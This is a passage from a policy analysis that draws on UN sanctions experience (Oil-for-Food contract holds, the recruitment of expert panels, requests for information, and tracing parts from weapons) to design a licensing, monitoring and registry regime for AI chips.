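Consensus explains only part of this, because the United States and Britain could put an overpriced contract on hold without anyone else's agreement. They had just shown with oil that holds could stop an illegal payment. But their reviewers were focused on finding weapons parts, and other members were already criticizing them for the number of holds. A British official told the inquiry that it was "politically impossible" to sustain holds on price alone without OIP's support. Some of the goods were also badly needed, and Britain decided that blocking them would hurt Iraqis more than it would hurt the government. That may well have been right for any single contract.

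The committee treated price as a matter of waste, although it also affected security. As the inquiry pointed out, the kickbacks could have paid for smuggled arms more dangerous than the dual-use items on hold.

Prices were hard but not impossible to check. After the invasion, US defence auditors reviewed 759 approved contracts and found potential overpricing in at least 48% of them, worth $656 million. The auditors had the advantage of knowing what to look for, but they found potential overpricing in 87% of the food contracts, and the market value of food is not especially hard to establish.

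### What the controls achieved and what they cost

The Independent Inquiry Committee criticised the programme but concluded that it had helped the international effort to deny Saddam Hussein weapons of mass destruction and had kept nutrition and health above minimal standards. According to the United Nations, Council members said much the same when they debated the report in September 2005, though they were judging their own work.

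The financial figures give this view some support. The $1.8 billion that Iraq diverted was under 3% of its oil sales within the programme. Without the escrow account, the government could have spent the other 97% as it liked. No one can cleanly separate the effect of the contract reviews from the effects of the arms embargo and of the UN weapons inspectors, who were in Iraq for part of the period.

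On the other reading, the controls hurt ordinary Iraqis and enriched the people they were meant to constrain. Holds plausibly did harm even though food and medicine mostly got through. In his early 1998 review, the Secretary-General warned that decaying infrastructure was undermining the value of the humanitarian supplies, and repairing it required pumps, generators and chemicals, the kinds of goods that worry weapons specialists. Kickbacks did further damage, because when prices are inflated by 10%, the same money buys about 9% less.

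The inquiry's announcement, carried by ReliefWeb, credits the programme with reversing a serious food crisis, so civilians were better off than under the embargo alone. They would probably have been better off still if the Goods Review List had existed from the start. When OIP applied the list to old contracts, many holds ended, which suggests that much of the earlier caution had added little security. Another possible explanation is that the United States accepted more risk in 2002 because support for the sanctions was collapsing. Both explanations are probably partly true.

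### Licensing AI chips

A list should be easier to write for chips than it was for Iraq's imports. Manufacturers publish their chips' performance, so an agreement could require a licence for every chip above a stated level and exempt the rest. Like the Goods Review List, the chip list would need frequent updating, preferably by a vote.

However, a list only identifies the sales that need a closer look. The Goods Review List worked because many goods were harmless whoever owned them. An advanced AI chip is more like the farm truck, because a reviewer cannot tell from its specification what the owner means to do with it. So the review would have to concentrate on the buyer, the site and the number of chips.

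Quantity matters especially, so a chip licensing office would need a running total for each buyer and its affiliates, including purchases too small to need approval. If orders of under 100 chips needed no licence, a buyer with 100 front companies could place one order through each and collect nearly 10,000 chips, enough for a large training run. Reviewers who checked each contract separately would see 100 small purchases. OIP made a similar mistake with prices. It reported suspicious contracts one at a time and never showed the committee a whole series of them.

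Delays would also do more damage, because an AI chip may be close to outclassed after six months on hold, while a water pump is still useful. A state could therefore greatly reduce the value of a competitor's order without refusing it. Short deadlines would help, as would a rule that a hold lapses unless the state gives a reason that fits the published criteria. But letting sales go through automatically after a deadline is safe only if someone has examined them carefully, and generally only two of the 661 Committee's 15 members did so.

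Commercial interests would be hard to keep out of a similar committee for AI. Iraq deliberately gave business to countries it thought sympathetic to ending the sanctions. Russian companies bought $19.3 billion of its oil, nearly a third of the total, and French and Chinese firms also did well, while US companies ranked 26th by country. Russia also objected to the sanctions on principle, so this trade may not fully explain why it opposed investigations. But Volcker told governments in October 2005 that "the politicization of the process" stood out, the United Nations reported.

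Chip sellers would have more influence than buyers, because few countries design or make the most advanced chips. Those countries' governments would be tempted to approve their own firms' sales and find problems with sales by rival firms. Reviewers would also learn how many chips each developer was buying, which would be valuable information for its competitors. Both are reasons to have a technical office make the first decision and to withhold full contracts from national delegations.

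Such an office would need powers that OIP lacked or thought it lacked: to reject an application, to demand an explanation and to investigate a pattern. It would also need oversight, since Sevan, who ran OIP throughout, secretly obtained rights to Iraqi oil for a small trading company and made nearly $150,000 from doing so. Regular outside audits and financial disclosure by senior staff would cost little compared with what a corrupt licence could be worth.

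The escrow account is the hardest feature to copy. The UN could insist on inspection before payment because it held Iraq's money, whereas a company building a data centre pays from its own funds. The nearest substitute would put pressure on the manufacturer by withholding its next licence for a customer until an inspector had confirmed that the last consignment was at the address on the application. Because chips stay useful for years and can be moved by lorry, inspectors would have to return and count them again.

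None of these measures would affect chips that never entered the licensing system. Iraq's largest source of illegal income was oil sold outside the 661 Committee's approval process, to neighbours whose economies depended on the trade and whose allies preferred not to press them to stop. A country whose economy depended on reselling chips would have the same reason to let them through. Inviting that country into the agreement and offering it a secure supply of chips might do more good than adding another layer of contract review.

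## Who serves on the panels: recruitment, nationality and technical skill

Investigators would have to find any chips that got past a licensing office. The UN's sanctions panels usually have four to eight members, so one weak or missing expert matters a good deal. Governments have found several ways to influence who serves.

### How an expert gets the job

UN Secretariat staff do most of the recruiting. They keep a roster that anyone can apply to join, and governments, universities and campaign groups can nominate people. The staff also advertise specific vacancies for at least seven working days and ask governments for names. Kapoor lists the usual requirements, including ten years' experience, an advanced degree and the ability to write a good report in English. But many of the 17 panel members interviewed for *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes* (LeBrun and Rigual, 2016) had come to the work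 by word of mouth or another route outside the roster.

The staff interview candidates and send a draft list to the sanctions committee under the no-objection procedure. Any of the 15 members can reject a name without giving a reason, though the objections usually come from permanent members. Once the committee clears the names, the Secretary-General appoints the experts in a letter to the Council's president.

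People disagree about who should have more say in choosing panel members. Some experts told a 2015 review of UN sanctions, published as a *Compendium*, that Secretariat staff lacked the knowledge to judge the expertise of the investigators they chose. These experts wanted the sanctions committees to play a larger part. Some governments thought the permanent members already had too much influence over the selection.

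Recruitment also uses up working time, because it starts only after the Council has authorised a panel, and the panel's end date is fixed. The Council renewed the Yemen sanctions in February 2018, and the panel still had no expert on armed groups in late July. Some of LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees had only seven or eight months a year for investigation. One estimated that a panel's coordinator can spend 40% of their time organising the other members. On those figures, a five-person panel does about three person-years of investigation a year.

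### Consultants on yearly contracts

The UN hires panel members as consultants, generally for a year at a time. They get no paid leave or medical insurance, and UN rules set their fees at "the minimum amount necessary to obtain the services required". LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees thought these terms put off senior people. The Secretariat has denied having trouble filling posts, though a post can be filled by someone who was not the first choice.

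The main argument for hiring panel members as consultants is independence. A consultant has no UN career to protect and so has less reason to avoid upsetting an important government. One panel member told LeBrun and Rigual that the Secretariat "seeks to avoid waves", whereas panels exist to uncover damaging information.

Experts who want a second year must reapply, and any committee member can then object to them. Someone who serves the maximum of five consecutive years on a panel goes through this four times. Several interviewees described governments blocking a reappointment in retaliation for an expert's work. The yearly contract therefore probably weakens independence more than it protects it. A single term of three or four years, with no renewal, would keep experts outside the UN career system without giving governments an annual chance to remove them, but it would also make a poor investigator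 harder to replace.

### A seat for each permanent member

The North Korea panel always included a national of each permanent member. Kapoor traces this to an informal understanding from the 2009 negotiations that created the panel. It left three of the eight seats for the other 188 UN member states. One of Kapoor's interviewees described the same constant presence on panels dealing with weapons proliferation in general, which would include the Iran panel of 2010–2016. (Nobody took up a post on its short-lived successor.)

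A panel monitoring a nuclear and missile programme has to cover nuclear technology, missiles, customs, finance and transport, so each field gets only one or two people. Reserving seats by nationality narrows the choice of candidates. If the missile post goes to a Russian, for example, the recruiters need a Russian missile specialist who wants the job and whom no committee member opposes.

The reserved seats had a purpose, because a permanent member is more likely to accept a report that one of its own nationals has signed. Chinese officials, for example, may listen more readily to a Chinese expert than to a British one, though no panel member is supposed to take instructions from a government.

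In practice, disputes among the permanent members affected the panel's work. NK News' *UN Panel of Experts*, part of a series of interviews with former members, describes evidence dropped from reports, resistance to investigating some alleged breaches and pressure to shorten the reports. Kapoor cites an account of members clashing over whether their job was to document wrongdoing or to gather information neutrally. The United States briefed the panel on how to do its work but left out the Russian and Chinese members.

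Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat, coordinated the panel from May 2021 to April 2023. He had to give up the post when the three Western permanent members disagreed with China and Russia over his role, according to NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations*. He later accused China and Russia of weakening the panel's report and obstructing its inquiries. He is not a neutral witness, but the other former members' accounts are consistent with his.

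### Objections, removals and an arrest

China blocked a British nominee to the Congo panel in 2010. Council members rarely blocked panel nominees, according to Congo Research Group's *Security Council undermines UN Group* (2010).

A more serious case arose at about the same time, when the Sudan panel examined bullet casings from attacks on peacekeepers in Darfur, a region under an arms embargo. Reuters reported that 12 of the 18 types bore marks consistent with Chinese manufacture. China replied that manufacturers elsewhere might use the same marks. It also campaigned to stop the report's publication, although the report did not claim that Chinese dealers knew where their ammunition was going (Lynch, 2010, *China Fights UN Report on Darfur*). The report came out in 2011 under the names of all five experts (Bifwoli, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2011, *Report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan*).

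Even so, Lynch (2011) writes in *UNSC Libya Independent Expert Panel on Weapons Proliferation under Threat* that a German expert who had found evidence of the ammunition was "driven off" the panel, but does not say who was responsible or how they did it. An objection to the expert's next contract would have been enough to remove the expert.

Three members of the next Sudan panel resigned in 2011 after UN officials declined to take seriously their complaints about its competence and neutrality, according to Africa Confidential's *Former members of the UN Panel of Experts for Darfur* (2012). They sent the Council their own report, which again described ammunition in Darfur that appeared to be Chinese-made. China said the report had no official standing and deserved no hearing.

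An expert can also lose a post because of a dispute about somebody else. Gregory Johnsen, an American, had been the Yemen panel's specialist on armed groups for two years when Russia put a hold on his reappointment in 2018. Security Council Report (2018), which does not name him, says Russia was apparently responding to an American hold on a Russian candidate for another panel. Johnsen withdrew before Russia lifted the hold. He gave his account in "Russia Got Me Fired From the U.N.," which Kapoor cites.

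By 2021 Russia was holding up whole panels. AP's *UN diplomats* (2021) reported that investigations in South Sudan, Congo and the Central African Republic were delayed and that the Mali panel's mandate was about to expire. Reuters' *Flouting UN sanctions in Africa?* quoted Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, complaining of "a predominance of representatives of Western countries". Diplomats said that Russia also wanted more posts for Russians. The complaint about balance had some basis, since the Secretariat itself has found geographic diversity difficult to achieve, but pressing it by stopping investigations did a lot of harm.

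Some objections to candidates are justified. The Daily Beast's *How a Man Linked to Prigozhin, 'Putin's Chef,' Infiltrated the United Nations* used leaked documents to describe one man's applications to the Central African Republic and Sudan panels. Yevgeny Prigozhin ran the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force active in the Central African Republic. A committee needs some way to keep out applicants with such ties. If members had to give reasons for their objections, at least to one another, they could more easily tell a justified objection from a grudge.

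States outside the Council can also put pressure on experts. On 26 March 2019 Tunisian officers arrested Moncef Kartas, the Libya panel's arms expert, at Tunis airport and accused him of spying. The panel was about to submit an interim report. The case seemed to rest on a radio scanner that plane spotters can buy for about $30, according to DW's *UN arms expert jailed in Tunisia on 'fabricated' charges* (2019). His lawyer said he used the scanner to find aircraft that had turned off their tracking signals and might be flying into Libya.

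UN experts on mission have immunity from arrest. Tunisia argued that Kartas, a dual German and Tunisian national, had come privately on his Tunisian passport and that his mission concerned Libya. Reiter and Talmon reject both points in *Germany weighs in on immunity of German-Tunisian UN arms expert* (2020). They note that the International Court of Justice has held that this immunity applies even against an expert's own country.

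A court released Kartas on bail after eight weeks, but Tunisia left the case open and kept his phone, laptop and documents. The panel suspended travel to Tunisia, an important base for research on Libya. That November, Germany's representative could not brief the Council as chair of the Libya committee because the members could not agree on a reference to the case. Kartas left the panel in February 2020. No one has established why Tunisia arrested him, and a researcher who knew him told DW that he could think of no plausible explanation.

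Fieldwork can be far more dangerous than this. Two members of the Congo panel were killed in 2017 while investigating in the Kasai region.

### Staffing an AI panel

Several of LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees valued diplomatic and investigative skill above technical knowledge, which they thought a newcomer could partly pick up on the job. But the study left out sanctions on nuclear programmes, and an AI panel's work would be closer to monitoring those. An investigator can learn to identify rifle cartridges in a few months, but probably couldn't learn to judge a developer's account of a large training run in that time.

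Such a panel would need at least four kinds of specialist. A specialist in the chip supply chain would know which distributor or server maker should hold the record of a sale. A data-centre engineer could estimate how many chips a building can run. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, a 14-megawatt supply could run about 10,000 of them. Someone with experience of large-scale training would judge whether a developer's reported utilisation for a training run was believable. A specialist in corporate finance would find out who owned the cloud company and who had paid for the chips.

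The specialist in AI training would be the hardest expert to recruit. Existing panels employ people who trace goods and money, and the power industry produces plenty of engineers. But few people have managed the largest training runs, and most of them work for the companies that the panel would investigate, mainly in the United States and China. Those companies pay far more than the UN. A one-year contract without insurance would mostly attract people who were between jobs, near retirement or willing to take a large pay cut out of conviction.

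Higher fees would help, and the UN could pay for them with voluntary contributions from states, which already fund the team that monitors the Al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions. But if the United States or China became the main donor to an AI panel, that country could threaten to stop paying.

Ties to companies would be harder to deal with than pay. A former employee who still held shares in one developer could profit from a finding against its rival. Panel members would also see commercial secrets and might be looking for their next job within months. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests closing a committee of AI experts to people with current ties to industry or government, including employees and well-paid consultants, but admitting former employees. That is about right for an investigative panel too, because a ban on former employees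 would exclude nearly everyone with the relevant experience. The panel would also need rules on shareholdings and a paid waiting period before members could return to the industry.

Citizens of any UN member state can serve on sanctions panels, but Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, is not a member. Under the same rule, an AI panel would probably exclude some of the people who know chip production best.

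### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN has already recruited AI experts for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, though only to review research. A draft from March 2025 proposed an advisory committee of 40 people and a separate committee of 20 experts. Morse and colleagues wanted the Secretary-General to propose the experts and a council of 40 states to approve them by a two-thirds majority. The General Assembly chose a single panel of 40 people, who serve in a personal capacity and whom it appoints on the Secretary-General's recommendation. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so no government can block a candidate alone.

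The scientific panel's size and task make a conflict of interest less serious. If one of its 40 scientists favours a former employer, the others can correct the draft, and Morse and colleagues suggest that the main report should include every credible position on a disputed question. But an investigative panel would have to decide whether a particular company had broken a rule. If only one of its eight members understood training runs, the others could not easily check that person's judgement, so the panel would need at least two such specialists, preferably from different countries.

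An AI monitoring panel could still borrow the method of appointment. If approving an expert required two-thirds of an agreement's members, one government could no longer block a candidate over a grudge. The United States and China would probably want guaranteed seats in return, like those on the North Korea panel. If they got them, their nationals should have to stay out of inquiries into their own country's companies. According to one of Kapoor's interviewees, experts on sanctions panels can choose whether to step aside in such cases.

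## How panels obtain information they cannot compel

Even a well-chosen panel has to ask other people for most of the information it wants. In the year to February 2016, the North Korea panel sent 748 requests for information to governments, international organisations, companies and individuals and received 215 responses, according to its report, which the UN Security Council published that month. The panel had no powers of subpoena or search, so it could not force anyone to reply.

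### The official letter

If an expert heard that representatives of KOMID, North Korea's main arms dealer, had been flying through Pakistan, they would normally draft a letter asking Pakistan for the dates, flights and visa applications. The panel's coordinator signs the letter and the UN Secretariat sends it, as Kapoor explains. Letters to companies and individuals go out the same way.

Pakistan did answer questions of this kind. *The 2016 UN Panel of Experts Report* (2016), an analysis from 38 North, a website about North Korea, recounts that KOMID representatives had passed through Islamabad and Karachi at least 28 times in under three years. Pakistan replied that its embassy in Tehran had issued the visas at the North Korean embassy's request, and that the forms didn't mention KOMID. This was probably true, but an internet search for one of the names would have turned up the US sanctions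 against him, and apparently no one at the embassy had done one. The United Arab Emirates sent records of 16 visits by another representative, who always gave tourism as the purpose and always left the same day, but the records omitted many of the onward destinations.

If the panel gets no answer, it can do little more than send a reminder, as it did 88 times that year, and note in its report that it is still waiting. The UN Security Council (2016) only "urges" states and other parties to supply the North Korea panel with information, and LeBrun and Rigual found that states under sanctions typically face no consequences for obstructing a panel. Delay also helps parties that do not want to answer, because a reply that arrives after the final report is useful only if the Council renews the panel.

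### How many answer

The North Korea panel received 215 responses, about 29% of the number of requests it sent. The share of useful answers was lower, because refusals count as responses. The total also combines governments and companies, so it does not show who failed to respond. Low response rates are a greater problem when a case needs records from several holders. If it needs records from four, and each has a 29% chance of answering, the panel will get all four less than once in 100 cases. Investigators can sometimes work around a missing answer, but many cases have to stop.

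The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) gives a more informative count. A table lists how many letters the panel sent to each state, how many replies it received and how many it was still awaiting. In May 2021 the UN issued a correction to replace the row for Italy, which suggests that someone cared about the figures. Such a table takes little work to produce and can embarrass states that don't reply, which is about the only penalty a panel can impose on them.

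Many states fail to report even when they are legally required to. States must tell the North Korea committee how they are carrying out the sanctions, but by early 2016, 90 of the UN's 193 members had never done so. The panel sent reminders to 93 states, seven of which had been on the Security Council in 2015. States must also report their cargo inspections promptly, and only one reported inspecting and seizing an arms-related shipment that year. The panel blamed inadequate laws, poor understanding of the resolutions, low priority and a lack of political will. Training could help with the first two.

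Russia did reply to the panel's requests, but it wanted proof before it would help. In 2014 the panel asked about a sanctioned North Korean company that seemed to be selling machine tools in Russia. Russia dismissed the evidence as unreliable material from a website, although the panel's sources included the company's own site. It also reminded the panel's coordinator that Russia had agreed to the coordinator's post on the understanding that whoever held it would screen out "unnecessary, unripe, and excess requests". A year later the panel asked about two North Koreans whom the United States and France had sanctioned. Russia said it did not know the reasons for those sanctions and would cooperate once the panel had "substantial evidence", which the panel often needed Russia's records to get.

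Russia was partly right, since a state should not have to hand over someone's travel records whenever a foreign government names that person. But Russia rejected both public sources and other states' suspicions, which left the panel with almost no way to begin an inquiry.

### Visits, interviews and public registers

Panels can also visit a country if its government lets them in. *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2024) records that Libya granted the experts multiple-entry visas only once during the mandate the report covers. They made two trips, met officials from 24 government bodies and twice postponed a visit to Benghazi, partly because the UN was short of money for travel. A panel can lose access by publishing a critical report. In 2013 Rwanda refused visas to two of the Congo panel's experts after the panel's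 accusations had led several donors to suspend aid.

Interviews can help when records are missing. Armed men had kept Libya's state auditors out of the headquarters of the national electricity company, which the panel identified as the main source of smuggled diesel. There was no audit for 2022 or 2023. The panel's account of the company relies partly on unnamed Libyan officials and members of armed groups. Readers cannot judge their reliability, but naming them could have endangered them, since members of a Libyan committee investigating the company had received death threats.

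Public registers carry less risk, but a company register holds only what the company chose to file, and the person who files the papers may not be the one who gives the orders. The North Korea panel's 2016 report reproduces an entry from Hong Kong's company register next to correspondence from the city's Housing Authority, which the panel had presumably contacted to check an address. The same report has better evidence in a case about armoured limousines, where emails show the owner of a Hong Kong company telling an American freight forwarder to make a false declaration. But a panel can get private emails only if someone hands them over.

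LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees also complained that they could not spend their budgets on access to information or install subscription reference material on their own computers. UN peacekeepers gave some panels good data on weapons found in the field, but one mission reported an arms delivery without telling the panel.

### Intelligence from governments

Governments know things that no register contains. They can give a panel a ship's name, a bank account or a satellite photograph, but they often withhold the source of a tip, such as an intercepted call or an informant. The panel then has to find its own evidence for a claim whose source it cannot examine.

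States also choose what to share. According to LeBrun and Rigual, some governments deal with panels mainly to expose groups they already want to target, and governments under sanctions help most when the findings are likely to flatter them. In one case a sanctions committee tried to confine an inquiry to non-state groups. When they found leads pointing to government figures, the experts lost their travel authorisation and support.

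Governments that choose which information to share can mislead a panel even if every item is accurate. If the United States gave an AI panel ten true reports about Chinese data centres, and China gave it nothing about American ones, the panel would probably find more Chinese violations, regardless of which country had committed more. It could correct for this only with sources that neither government controlled.

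A panel may need to question the same states it suspects of violations. In May 2026 the Libya panel found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye in breach of the arms embargo (Global Sanctions, *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*, 2026). Pakistan was then a member of the Security Council, and therefore of the Libya committee.

The political scientist Aurel Niederberger's *Investigative ignorance in international investigations* (2018) compares the methods of UN panels and finds that seeking information makes investigators dependent on the people they ask, which gives those people power. Investigators may therefore do better to leave some questions unasked. In a Graduate Institute interview, *PhD on Knowledge Practices in the Monitoring of UN Sanctions* (2018), Niederberger describes how experts respond to pressure through their choice of leads, topics and informants,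 so a gap in a panel's report may mean that the panel did not ask about the subject.

Requesting information can also give a panel some influence, because a trader who receives a UN letter learns that someone is watching. This matters less when the recipient is a government that already knows about and approves of the trade.

### Why companies answer, and why they refuse

Council resolutions bind states and apply to companies only through national law. Some companies answer panels' questions anyway, because appearing in a UN report is bad for business. 38 North points out that Mansudae, a North Korean firm that built military sites in Namibia, had an account with First National Bank and insurance from Old Mutual. Both are reputable South African companies that would presumably rather not be named in such a case. Some transport companies have lost their operating licences after a panel named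 them. A manufacturer that sold its goods in good faith therefore has reason to give the panel its paperwork quickly, before its bank questions it.

Pressure from banks can also encourage concealment. Court documents from a case in Singapore showed that Bank of China had told Chinpo Shipping, which handled ships trading with North Korea, to omit the names of the country and the ships from its payment instructions so that other banks' checks would not delay the payments. The panel would have been unlikely to learn this by sending a letter.

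A company may also have good reasons to refuse. Its contracts may require it to keep customers' details secret, or its government may tell it not to reply. An honest answer could become evidence against it, since Belgian and Dutch authorities have used panels' reports in criminal cases. Kapoor adds that sources may hold back sensitive material because some panels store it in unsophisticated systems. The guidelines of several committees, including the one on North Korea, provide for a database that both the panel and the committee can open, so a company that gives the panel its customer list may also be giving it to the committee's 15 member governments.

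### Who holds the records on AI

Monitors of an AI agreement would start with one advantage because a few large companies hold many of the useful records, though none of them has all the relevant information. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the incentives described above.

| Holder | What its records would show | What they would miss | Would it answer without a legal duty? |
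|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Sales to each direct customer | Resales | Sometimes, if its contracts allow |
| Foundry (a factory that makes chips to others' designs) | Chips made for each designer | Later buyers | Rarely; output is a trade secret |
| Server maker | Chips installed and delivery address | Moves after delivery | Sometimes |
| Distributor | Next buyer and stated end user | False identities | Unreliably; a small firm can close |
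| Cloud provider | Customer, number of chips and hours of use | Often, the purpose of the computation | Rarely; customers expect privacy |
| Power utility | Electricity supplied to a site | Number and use of chips | Rarely; it gains nothing |
| Bank | Payments, loans and account holders | Goods behind a payment | Hardly ever; secrecy laws apply |

Records from different holders are most useful when monitors compare them. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site that declares 5,000 chips should draw about 7 megawatts. If the utility's meter shows a steady 14 megawatts, the operator would need to explain the difference. Comparing a foundry's count of the chips it made with a designer's sales figures would show whether the designer had left some out. These checks would also make monitors less dependent on intelligence from rival governments.

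A legal duty to disclose would be most necessary for distributors, cloud providers and banks. Distributors are the most likely to be hiding something, and cloud providers and banks have promised their customers confidentiality. Utilities would need a legal duty too, if only because they have no reason of their own to reply. Designers, foundries and server makers are few and well known, so public pressure might work on them, but they might prefer a legal duty because it would give them a defence if a customer sued them for breach of confidence.

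### Writing a duty to disclose

An agreement would bind only its member states, so each would have to pass a law requiring companies in its territory to keep specified records, perhaps for five years, and give them to the monitors by a deadline, perhaps within 30 days of a request. The law should protect companies that comply from lawsuits, fine those that lie or destroy records, and bar the government from ordering companies to withhold answers. States would insist on an exception for national security, but the agreement could at least require them to declare each time they use it, so that the monitors could count the refusals.

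Some disclosure should be routine. If foundries, designers and cloud providers all filed totals every quarter, the monitors would have a baseline without requesting it or revealing whom they suspected. That would weaken the hold over investigators that Niederberger describes. The monitors could then save specific requests, such as for a chip's serial number or a customer's name, for cases where the totals did not match.

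The agreement should also settle Russia's objection in advance by specifying how much evidence justifies a request. The International Health Regulations, which govern the reporting of disease outbreaks, offer a model. Revill, Katz and colleagues (2021) note in *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* that the regulations use unofficial reports from open sources, though such reports are often not enough to trigger an international response. Under Article 10, when the World Health Organization asks a state to verify an event, the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. An AI agreement could likewise require a state to answer a credible news report without treating the report as proof of a breach.

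States will ignore a duty if ignoring it has no consequence, as many did with their reports on North Korea. Somalia's Joint Verification Team shows how disclosure can become part of a bargain. The Council had partly suspended the country's arms embargo, and from 2014 a team of independent experts and Somali security officers pooled data on incoming weapons and compared stocks with distribution lists. Revill and colleagues report more than 30 site visits by mid-2019, although the team had trouble getting into some armouries. For AI, a company's next chip licence could depend on complete records. This would put less pressure on the United States, whose firms design most of the leading chips. The main reason for the United States to disclose would be to get the same information from China.

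Employees may know about an undeclared training run before any outsider does. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, lets members of the public bring complaints about a state's compliance, but not anonymously. They had brought 183 by the time Revill and colleagues wrote. An AI agreement would do better to let employees give their names only to the monitors, and to keep those names and companies' commercial records off any database that national delegations can open.

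National laws of this kind would not bind a distributor in a country outside the agreement. Members could partly close that gap by requiring their chip designers and server makers to sell only to distributors that accept the disclosure duty by contract and pass it on to their own buyers.

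## Tracing components in seized weapons and tracing AI chips

A duty to disclose sales is most useful when an investigator can identify the exact item in question. In arms cases, investigators usually start with an object, such as a rifle from a captured store or a circuit board from a missile's wreckage. They read its markings, find the maker and ask each successive owner where it went. AI chips also have serial numbers and a chain of owners, but a smuggled chip is much harder to obtain than a spent missile.

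### From a marking to a buyer

Investigators tracing the surviving parts of a missile first need access to the wreckage, which generally means permission from the soldiers or police who hold it. They photograph each part and its markings, record the date and place, and ask the people guarding the wreckage how they obtained it. Conflict Armament Research, the London organisation that published *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024), investigates in this way. It uses pictures from social media only as background, partly because they often leave out the small markings needed for a trace.

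The markings on an electronic part usually include a brand, a model number and a date code for the period of manufacture. Investigators identify the maker and send it a trace request asking who bought the part. If the maker names a distributor, they ask the distributor the same question, and so on from buyer to buyer. LeBrun and Rigual found that panels' arms experts often work best alongside a colleague who covers finance or aviation, presumably because the next record in a trace is often a payment or a cargo list. The trail ends when a buyer has kept no record, gives a false one or doesn't reply, which often happens to panels.

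Small parts are the hardest to trace. A date code identifies a batch, which may contain thousands of identical parts sent to dozens of distributors, so even a cooperative manufacturer may only be able to list possible buyers. A serial number identifies one item, so it can lead to the invoice for that item.

Finding a company's component in a weapon does not prove that the company broke the law. It may have sold a voltage converter legally to a distributor in a country under no sanctions, and the converter may have changed hands three more times before it reached a missile factory. The sale may also have come before the sanctions, or the component may be counterfeit. But once a company learns from traces that one distributor's stock keeps turning up in missiles, it will find further sales to that distributor much harder to excuse.

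### A rocket, a dhow and a missile

On 12 December 2012 North Korea put a satellite into orbit with its Unha-3 rocket. Security Council resolutions forbade the launch because it used ballistic missile technology. South Korea's navy recovered pieces of the first stage from the Yellow Sea, and its defence ministry identified ten foreign-made parts from five countries, including temperature sensors and voltage converters. All ten were ordinary commercial goods that the main international guidelines on missile exports did not restrict, so a licensing system that looked only for specialised missile parts would have let them through. The UN panel on North Korea also examined the debris and traced British-made pressure sensors as far as a company in Taiwan.

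In Yemen, investigators tried to trace whole weapons. In March 2016 a French warship stopped a dhow in the northern Indian Ocean carrying about 2,000 assault rifles, 64 Iranian-made sniper rifles and nine anti-tank missiles. Investigators later found that the nine missiles came from the same production lot as one that Emirati forces had recovered in Yemen. This was good evidence that the dhow's cargo and the weapons in Yemen had a common source, but it did not identify the sender.

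The UN's Yemen panel ran into the same limit with larger weapons. It inspected the remains of ballistic missiles that the Houthis, the armed movement holding Yemen's capital, had fired at Saudi Arabia. In January 2018 it reported that the missiles were of Iranian origin and had entered Yemen after the arms embargo began in 2015. The panel found Iran in breach for failing to prevent the supply, but it had no evidence identifying the supplier or broker. Iran denied sending the missiles, and in February Russia vetoed a British draft resolution that expressed concern about the breach.

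Conflict Armament Research's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) describes the remnants of a missile that struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. The organisation's team examined them on 10 and 11 January and identified the missile as North Korean, probably a KN-23 or KN-24. On two later visits, the team documented more than 290 foreign electronic components of 50 models, mostly from the navigation system. Marks on the components linked them to 26 companies headquartered in eight jurisdictions. Companies incorporated in the United States accounted for 75% of the components, European companies for 16% and Asian companies for 9%.

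Half the components had readable date codes, and more than three-quarters of those codes were from 2021 to 2023. So at least about 37% of all the components were less than about three years old when the missile was fired. The latest codes showed that the missile was assembled in March 2023 or later, at most ten months before it hit Kharkiv. North Korea was therefore still buying foreign electronics after 17 years of UN sanctions, not only using up an old stockpile. Recent parts are also easier to trace because the sellers are more likely to have kept their records.

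These figures cover only who made the parts, not who bought them. Conflict Armament Research published them in February 2024, before it had sent its trace requests, so it had not yet traced any of the components to a buyer. No figure for the share it has traced since then seems to be public. It also withheld the makers' names and some of the markings while it worked with the companies, which makes sense because a company may be more willing to open its sales records if it has not already been named publicly.

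Investigators can sometimes learn from a single mark without a reply from a seller. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) covers the remnants of four more missiles. On one that fell on 18 August, investigators found the number 113, which they took to mean 2024 in North Korea's calendar, where 1912 is year one. If they were right, the missile was used less than eight months after it was made.

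### How to identify an AI chip

An AI chip is much easier to identify than a voltage converter. The module that holds the processor has a serial number printed on a label, and software can read an identity number from the chip. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, also builds a secret cryptographic key into its recent ones. In a process called attestation, a chip uses this key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip. The server that houses the chips has its own serial number, and its network adapters have their own addresses.

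No single company can trace a chip from the factory to the data centre. Nvidia knows which server maker bought it, and the server maker should know which server it went into. A distributor may have recorded only the server's serial number or the number of boxes. The data-centre operator knows which rack the server is in, but may not know where it goes if someone moves it.

A chip registry would combine these records. Every AI chip would get an entry when it left the factory, and each sale would count only after both the seller and the buyer confirmed it. An investigator with a serial number could then find the last confirmed owner in minutes, without writing to four companies. The registry would also need each chip's location and repair history.

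Broken chips would be a weak point. If an owner of 100,000 chips reported that 5% had failed in a year, 5,000 chips could leave the registry as scrap, and some might still work. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to take back the chips reported as failed, or an inspector would have to watch their destruction.

### The smuggling record

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Estimates of smuggling are rough because little of it can be observed directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

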